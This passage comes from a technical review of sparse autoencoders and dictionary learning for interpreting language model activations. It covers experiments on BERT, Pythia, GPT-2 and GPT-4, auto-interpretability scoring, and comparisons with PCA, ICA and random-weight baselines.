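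Gao and colleagues compared several of these on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. With 32,768 atoms, TopK did better than the ReLU and ProLU versions and about as well as the gated version. When they substituted the reconstructions into GPT-2 small, TopK preserved the model's predictions best. These are the developers' tests of their own method, and reconstruction is only a proxy for finding the right features.

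Quirke and colleagues went further and set every active coefficient to 1. Many atoms are interpretable only when strongly active, and an autoencoder might encode uninterpretable information in the exact strengths. They tested binary coefficients mostly on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Binary coefficients raised the average interpretability score but increased the error. They also produced uninterpretable atoms that were active very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each atom was active, the ordinary coefficients did slightly better. They suspect that binary coefficients moved the uninterpretable information into these frequently active atoms.

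### Choosing the dictionary size and the sparsity

The user still has to choose the number of atoms and how sparse the codes should be. Nobody knows how many features a network has, and published dictionary sizes vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many atoms as dimensions in their main interpretability comparison, O'Neill and colleagues used 22 times as many, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4.

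In large dictionaries, some atoms tend to stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that this could happen to up to 90% of atoms without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains inactive atoms to predict the remaining error. Even then, when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

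Reconstruction error can't determine the right dictionary size, because it generally keeps falling as the dictionary grows. At the extreme, a dictionary with an atom for every possible direction reconstructs each activation perfectly from one atom, but we learn nothing about structure from it. Even one extra atom can mislead. If g1 and g2 often occur together, the L1 penalty favors adding a fourth atom for the pair, because using that atom adds 1 to the penalty, while using the two separate atoms adds 2.

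Sparsity involves a similar compromise. A stronger L1 penalty or a smaller k discards more information, while a weaker penalty or a larger k lets the code become dense. As k approaches the number of dimensions, good reconstruction becomes trivial and no longer depends on finding the right atoms. Between these extremes, the best value depends on what the user wants to measure. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that larger values of k made atoms harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. But up to a point, larger values also made the dictionary better at recovering properties chosen in advance, such as the sentiment of a text, and reduced the number of output words affected by removing a single atom. Both measures became worse again at k = 512, with 768 dimensions.

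## What did the first sparse coding experiments find?

Researchers first applied sparse coding to language through word vectors. Each word has the same vector in every context, even if it has several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words of each pair with one made-up word throughout a Wikipedia corpus, and learned vectors for the made-up words. With ten pairs, these vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

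They then used sparse coding to find the parts of each sum. They learned about 2,000 atoms from 300-dimensional vectors and allowed each word at most five. Four of the atoms for "tie" corresponded to clothing, league seasons, goalless matches and electrical wires, and the fifth mistakenly corresponded to opera singers. They settled on 2,000 atoms by running the algorithm from several random starts and checking how many atoms reappeared. They discarded about 100 atoms as meaningless because these either had no words close to them or were used for a great many words. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui and colleagues had already used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to turn ordinary word vectors into longer ones with mostly zero entries.

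### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

A transformer's activation vectors depend on context, so they contain more than the meanings of single words. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used classical sparse coding with non-negative coefficients to fit one dictionary to the activations of all twelve layers of BERT. They used a single dictionary because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction that appears early should still be there later.

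One atom responded to the word "left". In layer 0 it responded equally to all senses of the word, but by layer 4 its strongest activations were all on "left" in the sense of "departed". A classifier that used only this atom's coefficient achieved an F1 score of 96.5% at identifying whether "left" was a verb, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The comparison slightly favors the atom, because its classifier only had to handle one word.

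Other atoms corresponded to patterns that few people would have thought to look for. One responded to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layer 10, 95.5% of its top 200 activations were on unit conversions, compared with none in layers 4 and 6.

Besides examining top activations, Yun and colleagues tested atoms on sentences they wrote themselves. An atom for runs of adjectives had a coefficient of 9.5 on its best example. The coefficient fell to 9.2 when they substituted different adjectives, 8.2 when they used negative ones, and 5.3 when they masked most of the adjectives. It was 0 on an unrelated sentence. This is good evidence about what activates that atom, but they chose the examples, and they did not change any activations to test whether BERT uses the directions.

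### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of BERT, so Yun and colleagues could not check their dictionary against them. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which started instead from artificial data with known features. Millidge and Black had mentioned this parallel project in the discussion of their SVD study.

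The team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, each representing a feature, and built each data point from about five of them, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features occurred much more often than others. The team also wanted features to occur together, as they probably do in language. But a reader pointed out that the procedure only correlated the features' frequencies, and that once these were fixed, each feature was active or inactive independently of the rest.

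They trained sparse autoencoders on these data and compared the atoms with the true directions, using a measure they called mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For true features f_1, …, f_m and atoms d_1, d_2, …, all of length 1,

MMCS = average over i of (the largest value of f_i · d_j over all j)

Each true feature is matched with the atom most similar to it, and the score is the average of these similarities, so the order of the atoms doesn't affect it.

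In the triangle example, atoms at 20, 110 and 250 degrees have similarities of 0.94, 0.98 and 0.98 with the features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so the MMCS is 0.97. The dictionary that got stuck, with one atom on a feature, one halfway between the other two features and one unused, scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.67. This score is high for a dictionary with only one correct atom because two dimensions leave little room for directions to be far apart. In 256 dimensions, 512 random atoms would score only about 0.19 against 512 unrelated features, so a score close to 1 is much stronger evidence that the dictionary has found the features.

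The Conjecture team acknowledged that atoms that are not the best match for any feature don't affect MMCS. A dictionary can therefore contain any number of duplicate or meaningless atoms and still score 1.

With 512 atoms, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. When the penalty was weaker, it could reconstruct the data well and still have the wrong atoms. The team and some of the researchers they had asked did not expect such a simple method to work, because they thought it might find directions that reconstructed the data but weren't the ones that had generated it.

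The number of atoms did not have to be exactly right either. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true size recovered nearly all the features, with a slow decline as they grew. Larger dictionaries needed a larger L1 coefficient only because the team had divided the L1 penalty by the number of atoms, so the same coefficient penalised each activation an eighth as much in a dictionary eight times larger. Sharkey later called this a silly choice. People who repeated the experiment without the division found that one L1 coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

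### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

Nobody can compute the MMCS with a real network's true features, so the team looked for other signs that a dictionary had the right size and penalty. They tried these signs first on the artificial data.

Dead atoms, which never activate, were one sign that the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Almost all atoms stayed in use as long as the dictionary had no more atoms than there were features. The largest settings without dead atoms were 512 atoms and an L1 coefficient of 0.177, which were within the range that worked.

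The training loss gave another sign of good recovery. As the team raised the L1 coefficient, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The L1 term was also flat over a similar range before it fell to zero, where no atoms were active. Recovery was good where the two flat regions overlapped. This makes sense because a somewhat stronger penalty does little harm as long as using each needed atom still lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the L1 penalty.

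They also compared dictionaries of different sizes, assuming that two dictionaries agree only if both are right. If the smaller one has too few atoms, it will learn mixtures of features or just the most common ones, and these won't match the atoms of the larger one. If the smaller one has the right size, the larger one should contain the same atoms plus some dead or duplicate ones, which MMCS ignores. If both are too large, they share the true features, but their surplus atoms don't match, which lowers the average. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has the right size, and it did in the artificial data.

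### Unclear results on a real transformer

The team then trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia and applied sparse autoencoders to its MLP activations. The results were unclear on all three signs.

None of the dictionaries had dead atoms, not even the largest, which had 102,400 atoms. Taken literally, this meant the layer represented more than 100,000 features. The team described this as over 400 features for each of the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, but the MLP layers they studied had 1,024 neurons, which gives 100 features per neuron. They told readers to take the result "with a very heavy pinch of salt" and suggested that noise might be keeping the surplus atoms active.

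The loss had no clear peak that would indicate a dictionary size. It fell sharply at about 1,024 atoms, but the layer also has 1,024 neurons. A dictionary of that size can reconstruct every activation, so the drop would occur with or without superposition.

Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would reach only about 0.14, even with 102,400 atoms to match against, so the dictionaries probably had something in common. But most of what one dictionary contained was missing from the others, and by the team's reasoning, at least one dictionary in each pair had to be wrong.

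The Conjecture report lists several possible reasons:

- The dictionaries were still too small.
- The autoencoders had not trained for long enough, although their losses had almost stopped falling.
- The activations contained noise, which the artificial data did not.
- A feature in a real network might be a spread of similar directions rather than a single one.
- The artificial data had too little superposition, with only two features per dimension, or the wrong frequencies and correlations.

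The fourth reason is the most serious, because it would mean that no single right dictionary exists. The team had no experiment that could distinguish it from the others. A reader also proposed running the method on data with few features, such as a dozen Gaussian clusters, to see whether it would still report many features. The team liked the idea but had not tried it.

The team also worried about cost. They had stored about 15 million activation vectors for one layer of a tiny model and trained autoencoders many times larger than the layer itself. If the number of features was really that high, they thought, extracting them from the largest models could cost more than training those models had. Building models without superposition began to seem more attractive to them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 because many people took it more seriously than the evidence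 justified, and he strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained.

### Smaller models and replications

The suspicion about training came from a second attempt in early 2023. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the artificial data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two, and used a much smaller language model. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and its MLP layers had 64 neurons each. The plots for the artificial data and the language model looked much more alike than before, and the team estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features.

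Sharkey and colleagues also labelled a random sample of 31 atoms by hand, and estimated from it that about 600 atoms in the dictionary were easy to label. Some labels were very specific, such as a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", a comma after a number, or the 9 in a date like 1950. But they marked six of the 31 atoms as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as possibly broken. Several other labels also combined unrelated things, such as "parking" and "Im". A random sample is better evidence than chosen examples, and this one shows that the dictionary had not removed polysemanticity even in a model this small. The team left comparisons with neurons and random directions for later.

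Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others had to write their own. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the results on artificial data in June 2023 and made the code public. It also mentions separate replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

Two weeks later, the same group repeated the language-model experiment on a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. They looked at the similarities of individual atoms instead of the average, and found that the atoms fell into two sets. Some had a near-perfect match in a larger dictionary. The rest had similarities of about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give in 32 dimensions. As the dictionary grew, the number of matched atoms increased, but the number of unmatched atoms increased faster. A set of atoms can therefore appear reliably in dictionaries of several sizes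 even when the MMCS is middling. Longer training increased the agreement, but so slowly that the group could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever match completely.

### Six hundred features in Pythia-70M

In July 2023, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* applied this kind of matching to an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M, a model that other people also used. The author trained two dictionaries separately and treated an atom as a likely feature if the other dictionary contained nearly the same direction. This gave more than 600 atoms, and the author expected that 8,000 to 16,000 could be found.

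The count depends on the matching, since the author checked only the 70 best-matched atoms by hand, for about two minutes each. One atom got a much closer look. It responded to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system for mathematics, and had a similarity of about 0.99 with its match. The author tried several things:

1. Deleting words from the context. Removing an earlier closing dollar sign reduced the atom's activation on the next opening one from 5 to 3.5.
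2. Sampling text from the whole range of activations, not just the top. Nearly all of it was LaTeX, but "$100 billion tariff" activated the atom weakly.
3. Putting every vocabulary item in turn before the phrase "for all $". Only 97 items lowered the activation, and they mostly had to do with money.
4. Removing the atom's component from the activations. This changed the predictions for LaTeX tokens and apparently nothing else, although some became more likely and others less.

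This test of a single direction was more thorough than any the GPT-2 study ran on a singular vector. But token-space projection returned no meaningful words for this atom or for any of the ten best-matched ones. Evidently, even in a model with only six layers, like Pythia-70M, a direction can have a clear meaning and a measurable effect on the output without producing a readable word list.

Atoms without a good match in the other dictionary looked more polysemantic, and most of them were dead. But after training dictionaries on more data, the author added that some unmatched atoms were also meaningful, because one dictionary had found features that the other had missed. The lack of a match is therefore a poor reason to discard an atom, even if agreement between two dictionaries may be a reason to trust it.

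### Anthropic's one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., October 2023) reported a much larger experiment on a simpler network, a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors, over 500 times as many as Conjecture had stored. More data made the atoms noticeably easier to interpret. When an atom stopped activating, the researchers reset its encoder weights to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

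The most closely studied dictionary had 4,096 atoms, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but it made up 81% of the tokens on which this atom was active and 98% of those where its coefficient was above 5. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who examined only neurons would have missed this feature. Removing the atom's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

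The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so this effect is separate evidence that the model uses the direction. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found an atom in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first atom's. They admit that they chose this atom, and the few others they studied in the same depth, because these were easy to test.

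For a broader test, they gave a language model an explanation of each atom and asked it to pick out the tokens that the atom makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. (Tests from the same year that also included principal components are a separate matter.)

To test whether the atoms only reflected patterns in the text, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the resulting atoms each responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to parts of LaTeX or code in ways that the team could not explain. The team concluded that training gives the activations structure that the text alone does not, but they based this on inspecting the atoms and did not compute a score.

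Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions to see how much of the layer the 4,096 atoms covered. The model's loss rose by 21% of the amount it rose when the activations were set to zero, so they say that the atoms recover 79% of the layer's contribution. With 131,072 atoms and the same L1 coefficient, the share recovered was 94.5%.

Such percentages can be misleading because they compare reconstructions with activations set to zero, which is a very low standard. Gao and colleagues got 98.2% on the same measure for their GPT-4 autoencoder, although GPT-4 makes much worse predictions from its reconstructions, as described earlier. The problem is probably milder for Anthropic's figures, because Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream, where setting activations to zero does far more damage than in a single MLP layer.

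The study also changed how researchers thought about dictionary size. With 512 atoms, one atom responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 atoms, there were three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 atoms, there were more. The team called this feature splitting. They suggested that real features come in clusters of similar directions, and that a larger dictionary has enough atoms to represent separately the directions that a small one combines.

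If so, the "correct number of features" matters less than Conjecture had assumed. A small and a large dictionary could both describe the network correctly at different levels of detail, even if their atoms did not match well. Besides undertraining, this could explain the low agreement in the 2022 experiment. It also makes it harder to say when a dictionary is wrong. Sharkey, looking back at the Conjecture report, thought that the atoms of sparse autoencoders were probably too fine-grained and did not reflect the units the network itself uses.

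### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million atoms. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of these stayed active. The Gao team trained its own dictionary of 16 million atoms for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. These autoencoders needed only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training compute, which settled the worry that the method would take too much compute to run on large models. How much compute a complete dictionary would need remained unclear. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for how the fraction of variance unexplained falls with compute. It gives about 24% at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and about 15% at the full amount, although the full amount is far beyond the data. The curve levels off at 9%, which they think could be unstructured noise, one of the things Conjecture had suspected in 2022. Larger language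 models also needed larger dictionaries for the same error, and no dictionary size was clearly the right one. A larger dictionary also doesn't show whether there is a single set of true directions, which depends on whether separate runs on current models agree.

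## Do sparse directions beat principal components?

Sparse autoencoders found many readable directions, and so did SVD in the GPT-2 study. To compare the two methods, researchers have to run both on the same activations and judge the directions in the same way. They usually use PCA as the form of SVD and give each direction an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a short written explanation predicts where the direction is active.

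### Scoring a direction automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the score for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to directions, in four steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record how active the direction is on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
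2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show GPT-4 five of them, with the activations, and ask for a short explanation of when the direction is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the score.

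Suppose the explanation is "legal terms" and the text is "the lawyer went to the court". GPT-3.5 might predict activations of 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 8. If the actual activations are 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 9, the correlation is 0.93.

Scores for real directions are usually much lower. The atoms of one dictionary are in no particular order, and among the explanations for its first five, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A low score can also be due to a poor explanation. GPT-4 described another atom as responding to the dollar sign. That explanation scored 0.38, but the atom was also active on "£" and "€".

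Newer versions use an easier task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the benchmark SAEBench, in which a language model predicts only whether a direction is active somewhere in a text and is scored on how many predictions are correct. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "fuzzing", in which the model judges whether highlighted tokens activate the direction.

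None of these scores involves the network's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter test, which replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes. Bills and colleagues tried this test too, but it takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), however, tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

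Bills and colleagues also searched for directions with high scores. They adjusted random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL to make them easier to explain, and reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search did not require the model to use these directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later reports that such scores don't separate trained transformers from random ones. The score is therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same activations than for measuring whether a direction is a feature.

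### The first comparison on Pythia-70M

In July 2023, the group that later published the Cunningham paper released preliminary results for one MLP layer of Pythia-70M. They scored 40 to 150 directions from each of five sources: a sparse autoencoder, the neurons, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA).

ICA rescales the principal components to equal variance, then rotates the axes to make the distribution of activations along each one as far from Gaussian as possible. Like varimax, it uses information that is not in the covariance matrix and returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

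The sparse directions scored clearly higher than the neurons and the random directions, while PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons. Only about the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, and later ones were not noticeably better than neurons. The study sampled the top components, which probably made PCA look better than a random sample would have. Although the top principal components were interpretable, the first singular vector of GPT-2's weights usually was not. But principal components and singular vectors of weights are different objects, and the two studies measured interpretability differently.

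The dictionary had 2,048 atoms for 2,048 neurons, so the sparse directions' better results can't be explained by there being more of them. They did, however, have the advantage of a threshold, which neurons and principal components lack. The encoder's learned offset is almost always negative, so an atom is active only if its reading exceeds that threshold.

When the group removed the offset from the atoms, the atoms still scored well above the neurons and the random directions. Giving the neurons and the random directions a negative offset and a ReLU raised their scores only slightly, if at all. The learned directions themselves were therefore better. Without the threshold, however, the explanations were almost useless for predicting how an atom's activation varied within random fragments of ordinary text.

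### How mixed scoring hid the advantage

In the same test on the residual stream, the average score of the sparse directions was no higher than that of the coordinate axes, which have no obvious reason to be meaningful there. But when the group scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the sparse directions did better than every alternative on both.

This is possible because the correlation over all ten fragments also rises when the predictions distinguish the top fragments from the random ones. Suppose a direction's activation alternates between 6 and 10 in the top fragments, which are mostly lists of numbers, and between 0 and 2 in the random ones. Given the explanation "lists of numbers", the predicting model might predict 8 for every token in the top fragments and 1 for every token in the random ones. The correlation over all ten fragments is then 0.91, although the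 predictions explain none of the variation within any fragment.

Some directions in the residual stream behave much like this and stay highly active through a whole passage. Sparse atoms tend to be active on fewer tokens, so a good score requires predicting which tokens those are. A direction that tracks the type of passage could still be a real feature, and the mixed score correctly measures it as predictable, but gives little information about how the model processes individual tokens.

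Scoring only random fragments avoids the problem, but the protocol uses just 640 tokens per direction, so a rare feature may never be strongly active in the sample. Cunningham and colleagues therefore kept the mixed score as their main measure and also reported the random-only score.

### The advantage shrinks with depth

Cunningham and colleagues extended the comparison to the residual stream in all six layers of Pythia-70M, with 1,024 atoms for 512 dimensions and 150 directions per method. In the early layers, the sparse directions scored much higher than any alternative. By layer 4 (counting from 0) they were level with ICA, and in the last layer they were barely ahead of the other methods. The random-only scores were lower overall, but the sparse directions were again ahead, especially in the early layers.

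Another test of the threshold problem counted only the K strongest principal or independent components as active for each token, with K set to the average number of active atoms in a sparse dictionary. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the gap.

The decline with depth could mean that sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers, or that the score is less reliable there. Features in later layers may be more complex, and it is often easier to explain them by what they make the model predict, which the protocol never shows to GPT-4. For example, one atom in the last layer predicts a closing parenthesis, and its token-space projection gives variants of that symbol. The text that activates it can be almost anything inside an open parenthesis, so an explanation based only on the input could easily miss what the atom does. But Cunningham and colleagues chose this example, and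 it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the score.

A direction's variance seems to be almost no help in predicting how easy the direction is to explain. Across the sparse atoms, the variance of an atom's activation had a correlation of only 0.02 with its interpretability score. Skew and kurtosis, which are high when an atom is usually inactive and occasionally very active, had stronger but still weak correlations with the score, between about 0.15 and 0.24.

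PCA can also merge properties that sparse coding separates. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied both methods to the 256-dimensional activations of a physics model. The sparse autoencoder had separate atoms for what the paper calls clean and auxiliary activity, while PCA combined the two in its tenth component. Both methods found related structure, which is some evidence that the structure exists in the activations. But this is one component in one model, so it doesn't show how often PCA merges properties.

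### A weak baseline for ICA

The comparison with ICA was less fair than the one with PCA. In the July 2023 study, the group fitted PCA to about a million activation vectors and ICA to only about 65,000. For the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues fitted PCA to as much data as they used for the autoencoders, 5 to 50 million vectors. ICA converged more slowly, so they fitted it to about 4 million vectors for the residual stream and 1 million for the MLP layers. ICA was still the best of the alternatives to the autoencoders, despite the smaller samples.

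Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that the software was also a problem, because the 2023 study used a standard implementation that is unreliable on language model activations. They found that the usual procedure converged in only two of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, even with a million activation vectors. When they scaled every vector to length 1 and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, ten layers passed.

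They compared the refitted ICA with publicly released sparse autoencoders on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from only a few directions. ICA was competitive with the autoencoders and did better than PCA. Annotators also gave high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components from three models. The annotators did not label principal components or sparse atoms in the same way, so this count can't be used to rank the methods.

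Liu and Han used fewer activation vectors per layer than the 4 million that the 2023 paper used for ICA. The amount of data may therefore have mattered less than whether the algorithm converged, although the models were different. This makes the 2023 paper's evidence that sparse directions beat ICA less secure than its evidence that they beat PCA.

### Replacing a name with fewer edits

Besides scoring explanations, Cunningham and colleagues tested how precisely each method could change a particular behaviour. They used the indirect object identification task, this time in Pythia-410M.

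They first ran the model on a target prompt, in which a different name is the right answer, and recorded the coefficient c̄_j of every atom at layer 11. Then they ran the original prompt and changed each token's activation vector from x to

x′ = x + Σ (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

where f_j is the direction of atom j, c_j is its coefficient on the original prompt, and the sum covers only a chosen set of atoms. If the set contains the right atoms, the model should predict the next word as if it had read the target prompt. They did the same with principal components. For each method, a search over 50 examples ordered the directions so that adding the next one usually brought the predictions closer to the target, as measured by KL divergence.

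Changing sparse atoms brought the predictions as close to the target as changing principal components did, with fewer directions changed and a smaller total change to the activations. This would be expected if a name corresponds to a few atoms, because replacing the name would then change only those atoms' coefficients. The difference between the two activation vectors can still have a component along almost every principal direction.

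The most useful control was an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty, which did not have the same advantage over PCA. Learning directions with an autoencoder is therefore not enough by itself to make small edits effective. However, the result covers only one task, and its prompts all have nearly the same form.

PCA is better for a complete edit. Replacing all the principal components reproduces the target activations exactly, while a sparse dictionary leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct. In the experiment, a stronger sparsity penalty left a larger divergence, which remained no matter how many patches were made. The missing information can be substantial. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with a sparse reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40.

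### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

Differences in reconstruction error are easier to interpret when both methods use the same number of coefficients per token. Delisle and Tan (2026) compared the methods this way for nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained outside PC1, because PC1 alone holds about 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and including it would hide most differences in the other components.

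Fixed PCA uses the next 64 principal components for every token. For each token, adaptive PCA uses the 64 components with the largest squared coefficients. The sparse autoencoder is a TopK model with k = 64 and four times as many atoms as dimensions.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
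| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other fixed set of 64 directions outside PC1 does better than fixed PCA on the data used to fit it. The autoencoder beats fixed PCA by a wide margin, but part of the margin comes from choosing different directions for different tokens.

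Adaptive PCA isolates the effect of choosing components separately for each token. It is sparse coding with the principal components as the dictionary. Because the components are orthogonal, keeping the largest coefficients gives the best possible code. In GPT-2, choosing components per token lowers the unexplained variance by 0.18, and switching to the autoencoder's dictionary lowers it by another 0.22. Switching dictionaries helps more than choosing components per token in every model except Pythia-70M.

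The codes aren't quite equal in size even though each uses 64 coefficients, because an adaptive code also has to record which directions it used. For GPT-2, this takes about 5 bits per coefficient if the directions come from the 767 components outside PC1, and about 7 bits if they come from 3,072 atoms. Adaptive PCA needs another bit for each coefficient's sign, while the autoencoder's coefficients are never negative. Fixed PCA needs no bits to record its choice, so the table favors the autoencoder most in that comparison.

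Delisle and Tan also used less data for PCA, fitting it to 1 million activation vectors and training the autoencoders on 5 million. They tested both on 100,000 vectors from the training set, which probably matters little, since the GPT-2 autoencoder's error on new text was also 0.14.

### Dictionary size and sparsity

The autoencoder's dictionary has more directions than there are principal components, and training has adapted those directions to sparse codes. Delisle and Tan varied the number of atoms in a separate set of GPT-2 runs, keeping k at 64. The unexplained variance outside PC1 was 0.176 with 1,536 atoms, 0.149 with 3,072, and 0.131 with 6,144.

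Each doubling therefore reduced the unexplained fraction by only 0.02 to 0.03. If the trend also holds for smaller dictionaries, one with as many atoms as GPT-2 has dimensions (768) would leave about 0.21 unexplained, compared with 0.36 for adaptive PCA. On this rough extrapolation, about two thirds of the improvement over adaptive PCA comes from learning directions suited to sparse codes, and about a third from having more directions. Training a dictionary of that size would be a better test.

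Dictionary size matters even less for the interpretability score. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as high as larger ones, although the larger ones explained more of the variance.

A dictionary can also be smaller in practice than its nominal size. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many atoms as neurons on MLP layers, sometimes fewer than half the atoms were active often enough to score. That left fewer scorable atoms than neurons, although many of these atoms were still easier to interpret than the neurons.

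## Do the learned directions beat random ones and simpler tools?

A direction can get a high auto-interpretability score because the network has learned to represent the property in the explanation. The score could also be high because the property is already obvious in the input text, or because a very large dictionary contains readable atoms regardless of their directions. Researchers randomise the network's weights to check whether the text alone explains the score, and randomise parts of the autoencoder to check whether the dictionary's size does.

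### Networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares TopK autoencoders for ordinary Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders for four altered versions of the same models:

- **Re-randomised:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original.
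- **Re-randomised except for the embeddings:** the model keeps its trained input and output embeddings.
- **Untrained:** the public copy of the model from before its first training step.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word gets a different vector every time.

The researchers scored 100 atoms per autoencoder with fuzzing, the test that uses highlighted tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The usual reconstruction measures also did not clearly separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In Pythia-70M, however, the randomised models scored lower, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

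The control suggests that the random network's scores come from consistent embeddings. Even a random network gives the word "file" a similar activation vector each time, so sparse coding can find an atom for "file", and the explanation "the word file" predicts the atom's activation well. This is impossible when the embeddings are inconsistent. The random network's score is correct, since the atom does respond to "file", but the network didn't have to learn anything for this to happen.

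Random weights also preserve sparse structure already in the input. If the input is a sparse sum Dz, a linear layer with weights W turns it into WDz, which has the same strengths z and new directions WD. In small experiments, random MLPs even made Gaussian noise easier to code sparsely. The researchers don't know whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in random transformers.

Token entropy did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. It is high if an atom's activation is spread over many different tokens. An atom active only on "file" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but atoms from randomised models mostly stayed active on only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is not enough to show that the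 network learned something, because the control also had it. An atom with high entropy is better evidence if its activation can also be predicted from its description.

Language may also be an unusually easy case for a random network, because a rare word is already a sparse, meaningful feature. In earlier work on chess games, sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

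### Recovering 3,200 known features

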